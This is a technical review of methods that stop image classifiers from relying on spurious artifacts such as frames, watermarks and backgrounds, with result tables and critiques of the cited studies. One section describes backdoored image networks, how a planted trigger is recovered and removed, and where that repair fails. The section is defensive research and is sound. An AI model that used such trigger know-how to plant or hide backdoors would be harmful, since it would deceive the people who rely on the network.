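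The size of the gain is hard to interpret. The test is circular, as already noted, because it inserts the same vector as the training. The corrected networks were also trained on halved activations, while the controls were not, so part of the gain may be unrelated to artifacts. Training a control on $0.5\,x$ without the vector would separate the two effects.

The attribution maps are better evidence, although the published comparison has only one example image per class. For the panda puzzle, the outlines of the puzzle pieces had less relevance in the corrected network, and the panda's head had more. For the mountain bike, relevance moved from the border to the bike and its rider, and the affected areas stayed the same throughout training. The correction for the mannequin head was more precise than the control's changes and removed less relevance from the stole. The correction fell short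 only for the ocarina pattern.

A vector can fail in this way even if it separates the example images very well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that vectors from linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

### Skin lesions and faces

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, tested pixel insertion with artifacts that vary from picture to picture. They trained separate networks with and without insertion, so their results are more about preventing reliance on an artifact than removing existing reliance. Some networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant in the ISIC 2020 collection, where dark frames and rulers are common. Others classified faces as male or female in pictures where 11.2% of the men and 1.4% of the women wear glasses.

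During training, the researchers inserted one type of artifact into randomly chosen images of both classes. They used six frames and 30 pairs of glasses, and they copied rulers from other images using segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. They scaled and rotated the frames and rulers at random. For testing, they inserted a separate set of frames and glasses into every test image and counted how many predictions changed class. Using separate test artifacts strengthens the design, because a network that had only memorised the training frames would do poorly.

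The table compares ordinary training with artifact insertion at 50%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is measured here on unaltered test images. DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, while the vision transformer (ViT) relates larger patches from all over the image to one another.

| Network | Artifact | Changed predictions, ordinary training | Changed predictions, insertion | F1, ordinary training | F1, insertion |
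|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Frames | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Frames | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| ViT | Frames | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Rulers | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Rulers | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| ViT | Rulers | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |
| DenseNet121 | Glasses | 7.8% | 2.4% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
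| EfficientNet-B2 | Glasses | 6.9% | 2.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| ViT | Glasses | 2.3% | 1.4% | 97.7% | 97.3% |

(For DenseNet121 with glasses, the paper prints an F1 of 98.78% after insertion, but its own difference column implies 96.8%.)

Fine-tuning helps most where the classifier relied most on the artifact. When ViT was trained without inserted frames, adding a frame to test images changed two thirds of its predictions, all from benign to malignant, even though no other network had a higher F1 on the unaltered frame-test images. In a hand-labelled sample, 26% of malignant images and 5.2% of benign images had frames, so the presence of a frame raised the log-odds of malignancy by 1.6. Inserting a frame into each training image with 50% probability reduces this increase to 0.18.

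Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the increase in errors as negligible, but in two cases their table shows a large fall in F1, of more than seven points for EfficientNet-B2 with frames and more than eight for ViT with rulers. For EfficientNet-B2, F1 fell further as frames became more frequent, to 73.0% when every training image had one. They recommend inserting the artifact with a probability of around 50%, which is a reasonable starting point. However, ViT changed more predictions (3.9%) with rulers inserted at 75% than with no insertion. The paper reports no variation between training runs, so some of these differences may be chance. Its row for ViT with frames at 25% also repeats almost all the figures for EfficientNet-B2. A developer should try several rates and check the accuracy on ordinary images each time.

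Counting artifacts in each class does not always predict what a network has learned. In the hand-labelled sample, rulers were more common on malignant lesions (29%) than on benign ones (21%), yet inserting a ruler mostly changed predictions from malignant to benign. The mismatch may arise because the sample combines images from ISIC 2019 and 2020, while the networks were trained on ISIC 2020.

### Adding a consistency term

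The classification loss compares each prediction with the label, not with the prediction for the same image without the artifact, so the artifact's influence can lower the loss on a single image. Suppose a network gives a malignant lesion a probability of 0.7 of being malignant, and 0.9 once a frame is inserted. The loss falls from $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ to $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. Only benign images with frames train the network to reduce this influence.

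A *consistency term* compares the two versions directly:

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \ell\big(f(h(x)),y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert f(h(x)) - f(x)\rVert$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises a difference between the outputs. The last term, averaged over images without the artifact, is the sensitivity $S$ from the first section, which Anders and colleagues use as a measurement. In the loss, it penalises the jump from 0.7 to 0.9 even though both predictions are correct.

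This is useful when the score itself matters, for instance if a clinic refers every patient above a certain probability. It also helps when labels are scarce, because the term can use unlabelled images. The classification terms have to stay, since a network that gives every image the same output would also satisfy the consistency term. Treating $f(x)$ as a fixed target is usually sensible, so that the prediction for the edited image moves towards the original one and not the reverse. The term suits precise edits better than crude ones, because an edit that covers or changes the core feature trains the network to ignore that feature.

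*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) pairs an affected image with a cleansed copy and edits the weights of selected layers so that the affected image produces the same activations as the copy. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, a single pair reduced the attack success rate (the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class) from 99.9% to 1.3%, with accuracy unchanged at 93.7%. Fine-tuning on 20 cleansed images left the rate at 13.2%, and A-ClArC with 20 left it at 6.3%. This suggests that pairing can work well with very few images, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of pairing, because the method also changes the weights differently from fine-tuning.

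### The same method against backdoors

Researchers who defend networks against backdoors arrived at much the same correction, but they usually have no example of the trigger and must first recover it from the network. For each class, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images from all other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target, and the pattern approximates the trigger.

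They then take a 10% sample of the clean training data, add the recovered trigger to 20% of the sample, keep the correct labels and fine-tune for one epoch. For the PubFig face dataset, they use all the training data because the dataset is so small. The table gives the attack success rate with the attacker's real trigger. In the first four networks, the attacker planted the backdoor by altering training images. In the two "Trojan" networks, the attacker designed the trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrained the network.

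| Network | Before | Recovered trigger inserted | Real trigger inserted | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

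In the control, shown in the last column, fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened the first four backdoors, so inserting the trigger was necessary to weaken them substantially. It was not necessary for the Trojan Watermark network. The largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. The fine-tuning took one to two orders of magnitude less computation than retraining from scratch.

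A fix based on an approximate trigger may not work on the real one. Wang and colleagues also tried switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Square network, switching off 30% of them reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. The search can also miss triggers. When they planted nine white squares as triggers in different positions on traffic signs, all with the same target class, one round found and removed only one. Three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. A developer who corrects an artifact should search again afterwards, since another may remain.

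Much of the work on backdoor removal in 2025 and 2026 concerns how to judge a repair. *SoK* (2025) reviews how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes average accuracy on clean images from preserving the network's benign performance. *TARE* (2026) calls for a comparison with a twin network trained without poisoned data before anyone judges how much a defence harms performance. Among the methods, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reconstructs the trigger's effect on activations, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) connects unlearning with networks' tendency to lose old knowledge when trained on new data. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024)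 reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, which people use to regain accuracy lost in a repair, can bring the backdoor back. The risk is probably greater for a Clever Hans artifact, because the original training data still contain it and using it still helps the network fit them.

### Why a Clever Hans correction is harder to verify

A backdoor repair has succeeded if the trigger stops working and accuracy on clean images stays the same. Success is harder to recognise with a Clever Hans artifact, because the artifact helps the network classify images of its own class correctly and often appears in the test images too. Anders and colleagues point out that a successful correction should therefore lower the measured accuracy. If 20% of a class has the artifact and accuracy on those images falls from 95% to 80%, accuracy on the class falls by three points. A correction that simply damaged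 the network could produce the same drop.

Testing the affected class separately with and without the artifact helps tell these cases apart. Yang and colleagues did this for a pattern they added to one class of CIFAR-10 and for the coloured patches on benign skin lesions in ISIC. The table gives accuracy on the affected class. Fine-tuning and A-ClArC used 20 cleansed images, and the paired edit used 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ISIC.

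| Correction | CIFAR-10, no pattern | CIFAR-10, pattern | Skin lesions, no patch | Skin lesions, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 100.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning on cleansed images | 89.0% | 99.6% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| A-ClArC | 76.8% | 79.3% | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Paired edit | 94.3% | 94.4% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

For skin lesions, A-ClArC reduced accuracy by 28 points on images with a patch and by 7 points on images without one. Most of the drop is therefore what a successful correction should produce. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 21 points on images with the pattern and by 18 points on images without it. No longer relying on the pattern cannot explain errors on images without it, so most of this drop is damage. The damage was hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell only from 94.0% to 92.4% across the ten classes.

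The developers of a competing method obtained these results from very few images, so the results do not show that A-ClArC generally does this much harm. The corrected networks of Anders and colleagues trained on far more data and matched their controls on ordinary images. But those results were averages over 100 classes, so an 18-point loss in one class would lower the average by less than 0.2 points.

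## Making edited images with segmentation and generative models

A developer can paste a watermark or a frame onto any image, but many artifacts can't be added as a fixed pattern. Examples include the scene behind a bird, the lighting of a photograph, the staining of a tissue slide and the sex of the person in a portrait, which can all predict a label. To make these artifacts equally common in every class, developers have to produce new versions of whole training images. They use segmentation models to outline objects, and generative models to create images or fill in missing parts.

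### Giving the object a new background

Compositing cuts out the object and puts it in front of another scene. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and a new background $b$, the edited image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot b$$

This is the blending formula for watermarks, except that the mask now marks the object, which stays unchanged while the rest of the image changes. The label stays the same. If the developer draws $b$ independently of the class, the background no longer predicts the label.

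Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, trained networks on such images and on the opposite edit, with the object removed and the hole filled. A picture of an empty pond has no correct label in a dataset of birds, so they trained the network only to avoid the original label. If $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the original class, the extra loss is $-\ln(1-p)$. For an empty pond that was originally labeled as a waterbird, the loss is 2.30 if the network assigns 90% probability to "waterbird" and 0.69 if it assigns 50%.

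They tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Filling the holes with a generative model raised accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds from 76.1% to 85.6%, and lowered it on birds with matching backgrounds from 98.4% to 95.2%. This may be because there are only two classes, so training the network not to answer "waterbird" for an empty pond trains it to answer "landbird", the opposite of the association in the original data. Adding images with random noise as the background brought accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds to 89.6%.

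The filling has to look natural. When the holes were filled with shuffled pixels, accuracy on mismatched birds fell to 71.7%, below that of the uncorrected network. The network can probably learn to recognise the shuffled patch and avoid the original label without unlearning its reliance on the background. On ImageNet pictures, Chang and colleagues removed a rectangle instead of the exact outline, because a hole in the shape of the object still reveals the object.

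The gains were much smaller on photographs from wildlife cameras. At camera locations absent from the training data, combining the two edits raised the AUC from 70.2% to 72.3%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The method also needs a box or mask for every training image, and drawing these by hand takes a lot of work.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) reduce that work by training a small network to find the objects. Their procedure has four steps.

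1. Label a few hundred training images by marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the object.
2. Train a detector on these labels and run it on all the training images.
3. Cut out every object and fill the hole it leaves with a generative model, which gives a set of objects and a set of complete backgrounds.
4. Train the classifier on random combinations, rotating, resizing and shifting each object before pasting it.

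They pick a class uniformly at random, then pick a background from that class. This makes the different kinds of scene about equally common, even though the scenes are unlabelled. One person labelled 287 Waterbirds images in a little over four hours, or roughly 50 seconds per image, and the remaining steps are automatic. The main experiments, including all the competing methods, took about 300 hours of GPU time.

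The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50. The right-hand column gives the results when the researchers removed the 240 mismatched birds from the training data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on data in which all groups are equally common. The generic augmentation blends images and changes their colours at random.

| Training | With mismatched birds | Without mismatched birds |
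|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Heavy generic augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| The 2021 compositing method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

If the training data contain some birds on mismatched backgrounds, DFR comes within 2.3 points of background swapping without any edited images, although it needs group labels. Background swapping is far more valuable when there are no such birds, because DFR then has no examples to reweight. The generic augmentation made the results worse, so altering images at random does not replace separating the object from its background.

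These figures probably overstate how well compositing works, because the Waterbirds test images are composites too. Chang and colleagues avoided a similar problem on ImageNet. They left out their edit that swaps in backgrounds from other classes, because the test set's creators had made its images the same way.

Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, which consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds in different surroundings. Among the networks trained on its six tasks, theirs had the highest worst-group accuracy on four, and the 2021 method had the highest on the other two. CLIP, a network trained to match web images with captions, did better than both on three of the tasks without training on Spawrious, though its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5%. Background swapping improved most on ordinary training on a set of generated vehicles, where it reached 87.2% compared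 with 9.5%. Using exact masks instead of the detector's raised this to 90.1%.

A mask that is too large leaves a rim of the old surroundings around the bird, and that rim still predicts the label. If the mask is too small, parts of the bird stay in the background, and the generative model may complete them into a new bird. The method therefore uses a strict mask to cut out the bird and a generous one to clear the background. Training the detector on labels that covered too little lowered accuracy sharply, while labels that covered too much hardly changed the results.

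The quality of the filling mattered little here. Replacing the generative model with the average colour of the picture made the result only about two points worse. In the 2021 method, an empty scene differs from the original photograph only in the filled hole, whereas here the picture also contains another object, which determines the label.

Compositing cannot correct an artifact that is part of the object, such as its colour or the light falling on it. It also produces implausible pictures, because it does not match the object to the perspective or content of its new scene.

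### Edits that flip the classifier's decision

Compositing also requires the developer to know that the artifact is in the background. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses the classifier itself to find the edits.

1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its own.
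2. With a generative model, change the image as little as possible until the classifier assigns it to the chosen class.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a *teacher*, a person or another model, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
5. After going through the dataset, retrain the classifier and start again.

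(The paper's text also adds the images whose class did change, with the new label, but its printed algorithm leaves them out.)

Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair in portraits, and very few of the blond people in its training data are men. It may learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. When the generative model edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier stops predicting "blond", it may give her a man's face and leave her hair unchanged. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the image is added to the training data as an example of a blond man. The loop has then added an example to the rare group without anyone specifying that sex was the artifact.

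Following the classifier's gradient directly would usually produce an adversarial example, with changes that a person can't see. CFKD therefore passes the gradient through a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into an image in many small steps, to keep the edited image realistic. An edit can still be useless if it changes hair color and sex together, because the resulting dark-haired man is a typical training image and the rare groups stay as rare as before. Bender and colleagues chose a recent generator, SCE, partly to avoid edits that change both.

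Choosing the best round of retraining is also hard, because the validation images may contain the same artifact as the training images. The researchers therefore also edit the validation images and measure the *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the classifier relies on hair, an edit must change the hair to flip its decision, and the teacher accepts the edit.

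They tested the method on five datasets. In the first four, they used 1,000 images and made the artifact correlate strongly with the class (a correlation parameter of 0.96). The fifth has 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles. The classifier should sort these by their layers of cells, but later-stage follicles are usually also larger. Size is an artifact that no one can paste into an image, and an attribution map would not show it clearly either.

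The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A network that relies entirely on the artifact gets about 50%, because it is right on two groups and wrong on the other two. RR-ClArC penalises the network for relying on the direction in its activations that represents the artifact.

| Task | Artifact | No correction | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
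| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital that made the slide | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of a follicle | Size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD performed best on four of the five, although the competing methods had perfect group labels and CFKD had none. It also worked on the squares and the copyright tags when the artifact matched the class in every training image, a case where DFR and RR-ClArC lack the groups they need.

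But CFKD also had an advantage, because the teacher in most experiments was an "oracle", a network trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. The figures therefore measure what the loop achieves with a very good teacher, and a developer who had such data could train on it directly. CFKD also improved accuracy when there was no correlation to remove. Bender and colleagues attribute this to other, unknown artifacts, but the gain may also have come from general knowledge the oracle had learned from its larger dataset.

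The researchers used human teachers only in an experiment with the squares, which ran for one round at a weaker correlation of 0.6. The human teachers improved the network, as did an automatic teacher that checked whether an edit fell inside a mask of the core feature. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's performance to chance, so the gain depends on the teacher's judgement and not just on having more images. Teachers need no knowledge of machine learning, but a person has to compare each pair of images, which the researchers consider impractical for thousands of pairs.

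The results also depend on the generator. On tissue slides, three older generators left accuracy between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than without correction, while SCE raised it to 78.7%. The paper attributes such failures to generators that favour small features, fail to reach the chosen class or produce too little variety. On the smiling task, however, one of the three, ACE, did almost as well as SCE. A generator that works on portraits may thus fail on medical images, so a developer should inspect its edits before asking anyone to label them.

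### Training the activations to ignore the background

Background swapping and CFKD both use edited images as extra labelled examples, so the network may still encode the artifact, as with A-ClArC. But a developer who has several versions of the same object can also train the network to give them similar activations, which is close to the stricter condition $\varphi(h(x)) = \varphi(x)$ from the first section.

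In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) make four new versions of each training image. A detector finds the object from its class name, a segmentation model outlines it, and a diffusion model repaints everything else from a written description of a scene, such as a misty lake or a forest floor. They then paste the original object back, so the repainting can alter the object only at its edges.

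For Waterbirds, this meant generating 19,024 images with 20 denoising steps each, which takes considerably more computation than pasting in existing backgrounds. The researchers discard any version in which the detector no longer finds the object. For fox and wolf photographs from NICO++, which sorts pictures by their surroundings, 8,326 of a possible 10,030 images remained after these checks. The checks do not confirm that the new scene matches its description, so an image may end up with the wrong background label.

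The network first trains without class labels. For each object in a batch, it receives two versions with different backgrounds and turns them into vectors $z$ and $z^{+}$. The loss for $z$ is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\cos(z,\, z^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{n} e^{\cos(z,\, z_n)/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including $z^{+}$, and $\tau = 0.2$. Suppose $z$ comes from a gull on a lake, $z^{+}$ from the same gull in a forest, and the only other image shows a sparrow on a lake. If the similarity is 0.5 to the gull and 0.7 to the sparrow, the loss is 1.31. With the two similarities exchanged, it is 0.31. Other images in the batch often share the background of $z$, while $z^{+}$ never does, so grouping images by background increases the loss.

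The researchers then fine-tune the network for classification with GroupDRO, an objective that gives the most weight to the groups with the highest loss. This requires group labels for the original training images as well as the generated images, whose labels come from the descriptions.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to 92.5%, but DFR reached 92.3% in the same comparison without generated images. On NICO++, the figures were 87.4% and 87.3%, with almost four points of variation between runs. The clearest gain was on MetaShift, where the training photographs show cats indoors and dogs outdoors and the test photographs show both on shelves. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best competing method. MetaShift is better evidence than Waterbirds because its test images are real photographs in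 a setting the generator was not used to produce, though there are only 460.

Leaving out the stage without class labels lowered the Waterbirds result to 89.6%, so matching the activations added about three points over the generated images alone. Using the same learning rate for all layers lowered it further, to 85.8%. Yadav and colleagues normally train the early layers more slowly to preserve what those layers learned in the first stage.

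Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, replace the pairs with a fixed target for each object. They start from the image encoder of CLIP or of SigLIP 2, a similar model, and keep a frozen copy as a teacher. They paste a cut-out object onto $K$ random backgrounds, compute the teacher's activations for each composite and average them. Scaled to length 1, the average is the object's *anchor* $a$. The encoder being trained, the student, then receives the same object on other random backgrounds and minimises

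$$1 - \cos\big(\varphi(\tilde{x}),\, a\big)$$

Averaging helps because these encoders represent a scene roughly as the sum of its parts, $\varphi(\tilde{x}) \approx v_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{background}}$. The average is then close to $v_{\text{object}}$ plus the mean background vector, which is the same for every object and so cannot help to tell classes apart. The remaining variance from the particular backgrounds is proportional to $1/K$. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.1% with $K = 1$ and 92.1% with $K = 16$. A single background works fairly well because the student has to map many different scenes to the same target, so it cannot use the background of its input to predict that target.

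To test the encoders, Zaazou and Thomas trained a linear classifier on their activations, using a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background. Worst-group accuracy was 24.5% with the original CLIP encoder and 91.8% after the new training. A control encoder trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels reached 71.4%, so the fixed targets account for much of the gain. The new training also reduced how far swapping the background moved the average activations of each type of bird. Relative to the spread within a type, the shift fell from 30.4 in the original encoder to 2.2, compared with 9.8 in the control.

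The composites came from the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds, so results on real photographs matter more. When the linear classifiers were used to tell similar bird species apart in natural images, worst-group accuracy improved by more than 10 points over the original encoders. For cars and trucks from NICO++, it improved by 30 points with CLIP, even though the composites contained no trucks.

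Another experiment shows that a high score on Waterbirds can be misleading. The researchers replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but on the two pairs of species in natural photographs it fell to 11.7% and 7.1%. Matching activations across backgrounds removes the background's effect with any target, but only a meaningful target preserves what the encoder had learned about other birds.

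The method needs relatively few cut-out objects. Fifty birds, each placed on at least 16 backgrounds, gave results within three points of those from about 5,000. Masks that were somewhat too large or too small lowered accuracy by less than two points with CLIP, while plain bounding boxes reduced worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The larger drawback is that after training on birds, the encoder could no longer reliably recognise scenes or other kinds of object. A developer therefore needs a separate encoder for each broad category and should keep the original for tasks in which the surroundings matter.

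## When edits miss an artifact or damage the object

Training on edited images can go wrong in two ways. The edits may leave an artifact unchanged, and the network may then rely on it more than before. An edit may also change the core feature while the label stays the same. For example, repainting a bird along with the pond behind it, but keeping the label, trains the network to ignore the bird. *Coverage* is the set of artifacts that the training edits vary. A *false accept* is an edited image that passes the developer's check even though the edit changed the core feature.

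### Correcting one artifact can increase reliance on another

Li and colleagues found that reducing a network's reliance on one artifact often increases its reliance on another. They call this the Whac-A-Mole effect. They measured it on UrbanCars, their dataset in which the background and a second object are both artifacts.

The measure is a *gap*, the accuracy on an unusual group of cars minus the average accuracy. The background gap uses cars for which only the background doesn't match the type of car, and the object gap uses those for which only the object doesn't match. The table compares the GroupDRO objective with a method that discards training images until all groups are the same size. Both corrections need artifact labels.

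| Training | Labelled artifacts | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Equal group sizes | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
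| Equal group sizes | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Equal group sizes | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With labels for only one artifact, the gap for that artifact shrank or disappeared, but the gap for the other at least doubled. Using labels for both artifacts avoided this but lowered average accuracy. The drop was largest with equal group sizes, probably because cutting all eight groups down to the size of the rarest leaves only about 80 of the 8,000 training images.

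Some methods use no group labels and instead infer the groups from the predictions of a briefly trained network. They have the same problem, because a network learns different artifacts at different times. After one epoch on UrbanCars, the network's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one such method, left a background gap of −4.2 and an object gap of −24.7 when it used the network from the first epoch, and gaps of −21.5 and −6.8 respectively when it used the network from the second.

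Edits can have the same effect, although the evidence is weaker. On UrbanCars, the 2021 compositing method of Chang and colleagues removed the object gap but left the background gap at −16.0, slightly worse than with ordinary training. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. Adding a watermark to the test images then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 points without the retraining. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images.

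One remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer on each kind of edit. Another small classifier estimates which kind of edit a picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars this reduced the gaps to −2.1 and −2.7, and to −5.9 when neither artifact matched. The method needs an edit for every artifact, so the developer has to know all of them beforehand. A test on known artifacts will not reveal a new reliance on an unknown one, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also points out.

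### A rule for partial coverage

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to later work, and *MiMu* (2025) still describes the interaction of several artifacts as unknown. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a theory for a simple linear model. In this single-author preprint, Alavi declares that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and program the experiments, interpret the results and write the text, and that an AI-based review checked the proofs. The central derivation is short enough to check by hand, but the experimental results are provisional until someone else reproduces them.

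In the model, an image consists of a core feature and several artifacts. Each of them either agrees or disagrees with the label, independently of the others. If a feature agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training images, its strength is

$$s = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With enough data, logistic regression gives each feature this influence, because the log-odds from independent clues add. If the developer edits every training image so that an artifact takes a random value, the artifact agrees with the label half of the time, and its strength is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$.

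Consider a group of images in which the core feature agrees with the label. The classifier gets this group right exactly when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{uncovered, disagree}} s_j > 0$$

Suppose the core has strength 1, the background 2 and the watermark 1.5, which correspond to agreement with the label in 73%, 88% and 82% of the training images. The table gives the left-hand side of the rule for each group, where a "reversed" artifact is one that disagrees with the label.

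| Artifacts covered by the edits | Neither reversed | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Background | +2.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Watermark | +3.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Both | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Covering the background improves the worst group from −2.5 to −0.5, but the group with only the watermark reversed falls from +1.5 to −0.5. The classifier used to get that group right because the background outweighed the misleading watermark, and the core feature alone is too weak to outweigh it. The worst group is also still misclassified, so in this example the edit has added a misclassified group without yet correcting one.

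In general, covering an artifact makes the classifier stop classifying a group correctly if the artifact agrees with the label there and the group's value is positive but no larger than the artifact's strength. The worst group is the one in which every uncovered artifact disagrees with the label. Its value is the core strength minus the strengths of all uncovered artifacts, so covering more artifacts can only raise it. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, even though accuracy on other groups can.

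The rule also means that a developer does not always have to cover every artifact, and that the smallest sufficient set of edits starts with the strongest ones. If the core had a strength of 1.8, covering only the background, which has a strength of 2, would be enough because the remaining watermark has a strength of 1.5. Covering only the watermark would leave the background, which is stronger than the core.

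The same rule holds in a second version of the model, in which the core feature and all uncovered artifacts agree with every training label. In this version, a feature's strength is the square of its size in the input, so a visually prominent artifact can outweigh the core feature even when the core feature alone would classify every training image correctly.

All of this assumes that the developer edits every image. If they edit only half, an artifact that agreed with 90% of the labels still agrees with 70%, and its strength falls from 2.2 to about 0.85 instead of zero. In simulations with half the images edited, only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. The artifact could still support some groups, but the correction was also incomplete.

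### The rule in deep networks

To test the rule on photographs, Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two artifacts. The background matched the bird type in 95% of the training images, and a half-transparent "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matched it in 90%. Alavi used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and averaged the results over five runs.

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Covering the background raised it to 93.4%, covering the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and covering both raised it to 98.2%. But covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only the watermark reversed, and covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds with only the background reversed.

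The directions of these changes agree with the rule. Under the rule, reversing the background should also stop mattering once the edits cover it, and accuracy was almost the same on birds with only the watermark reversed (93.5%) as on birds with both the watermark and background reversed (93.4%). Accuracy fell much less than in the linear model, where a whole group is misclassified at once. In real photographs, some birds are easier to recognise than others, so only the hardest ones become misclassified when an artifact stops helping.

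The losses were larger when the core feature was hard to learn. In another experiment, a small network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The images contained a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. With ordinary training, the network scored 99.2% on images like those in the training set and 0.0% when all four artifacts were reversed. Covering one more artifact lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average in the groups where that artifact agreed with the label and another uncovered artifact was reversed.

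Covering all four artifacts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but accuracy on images like those in the training set fell to 73.0%, because the network could recognise only about 73% of the animals without help from the artifacts. This also explains why one prediction failed. In groups where the edits already covered every reversed artifact, covering another one should have left accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Some animals in these groups were hard to recognise, and the network had been using the remaining artifacts to classify them correctly.

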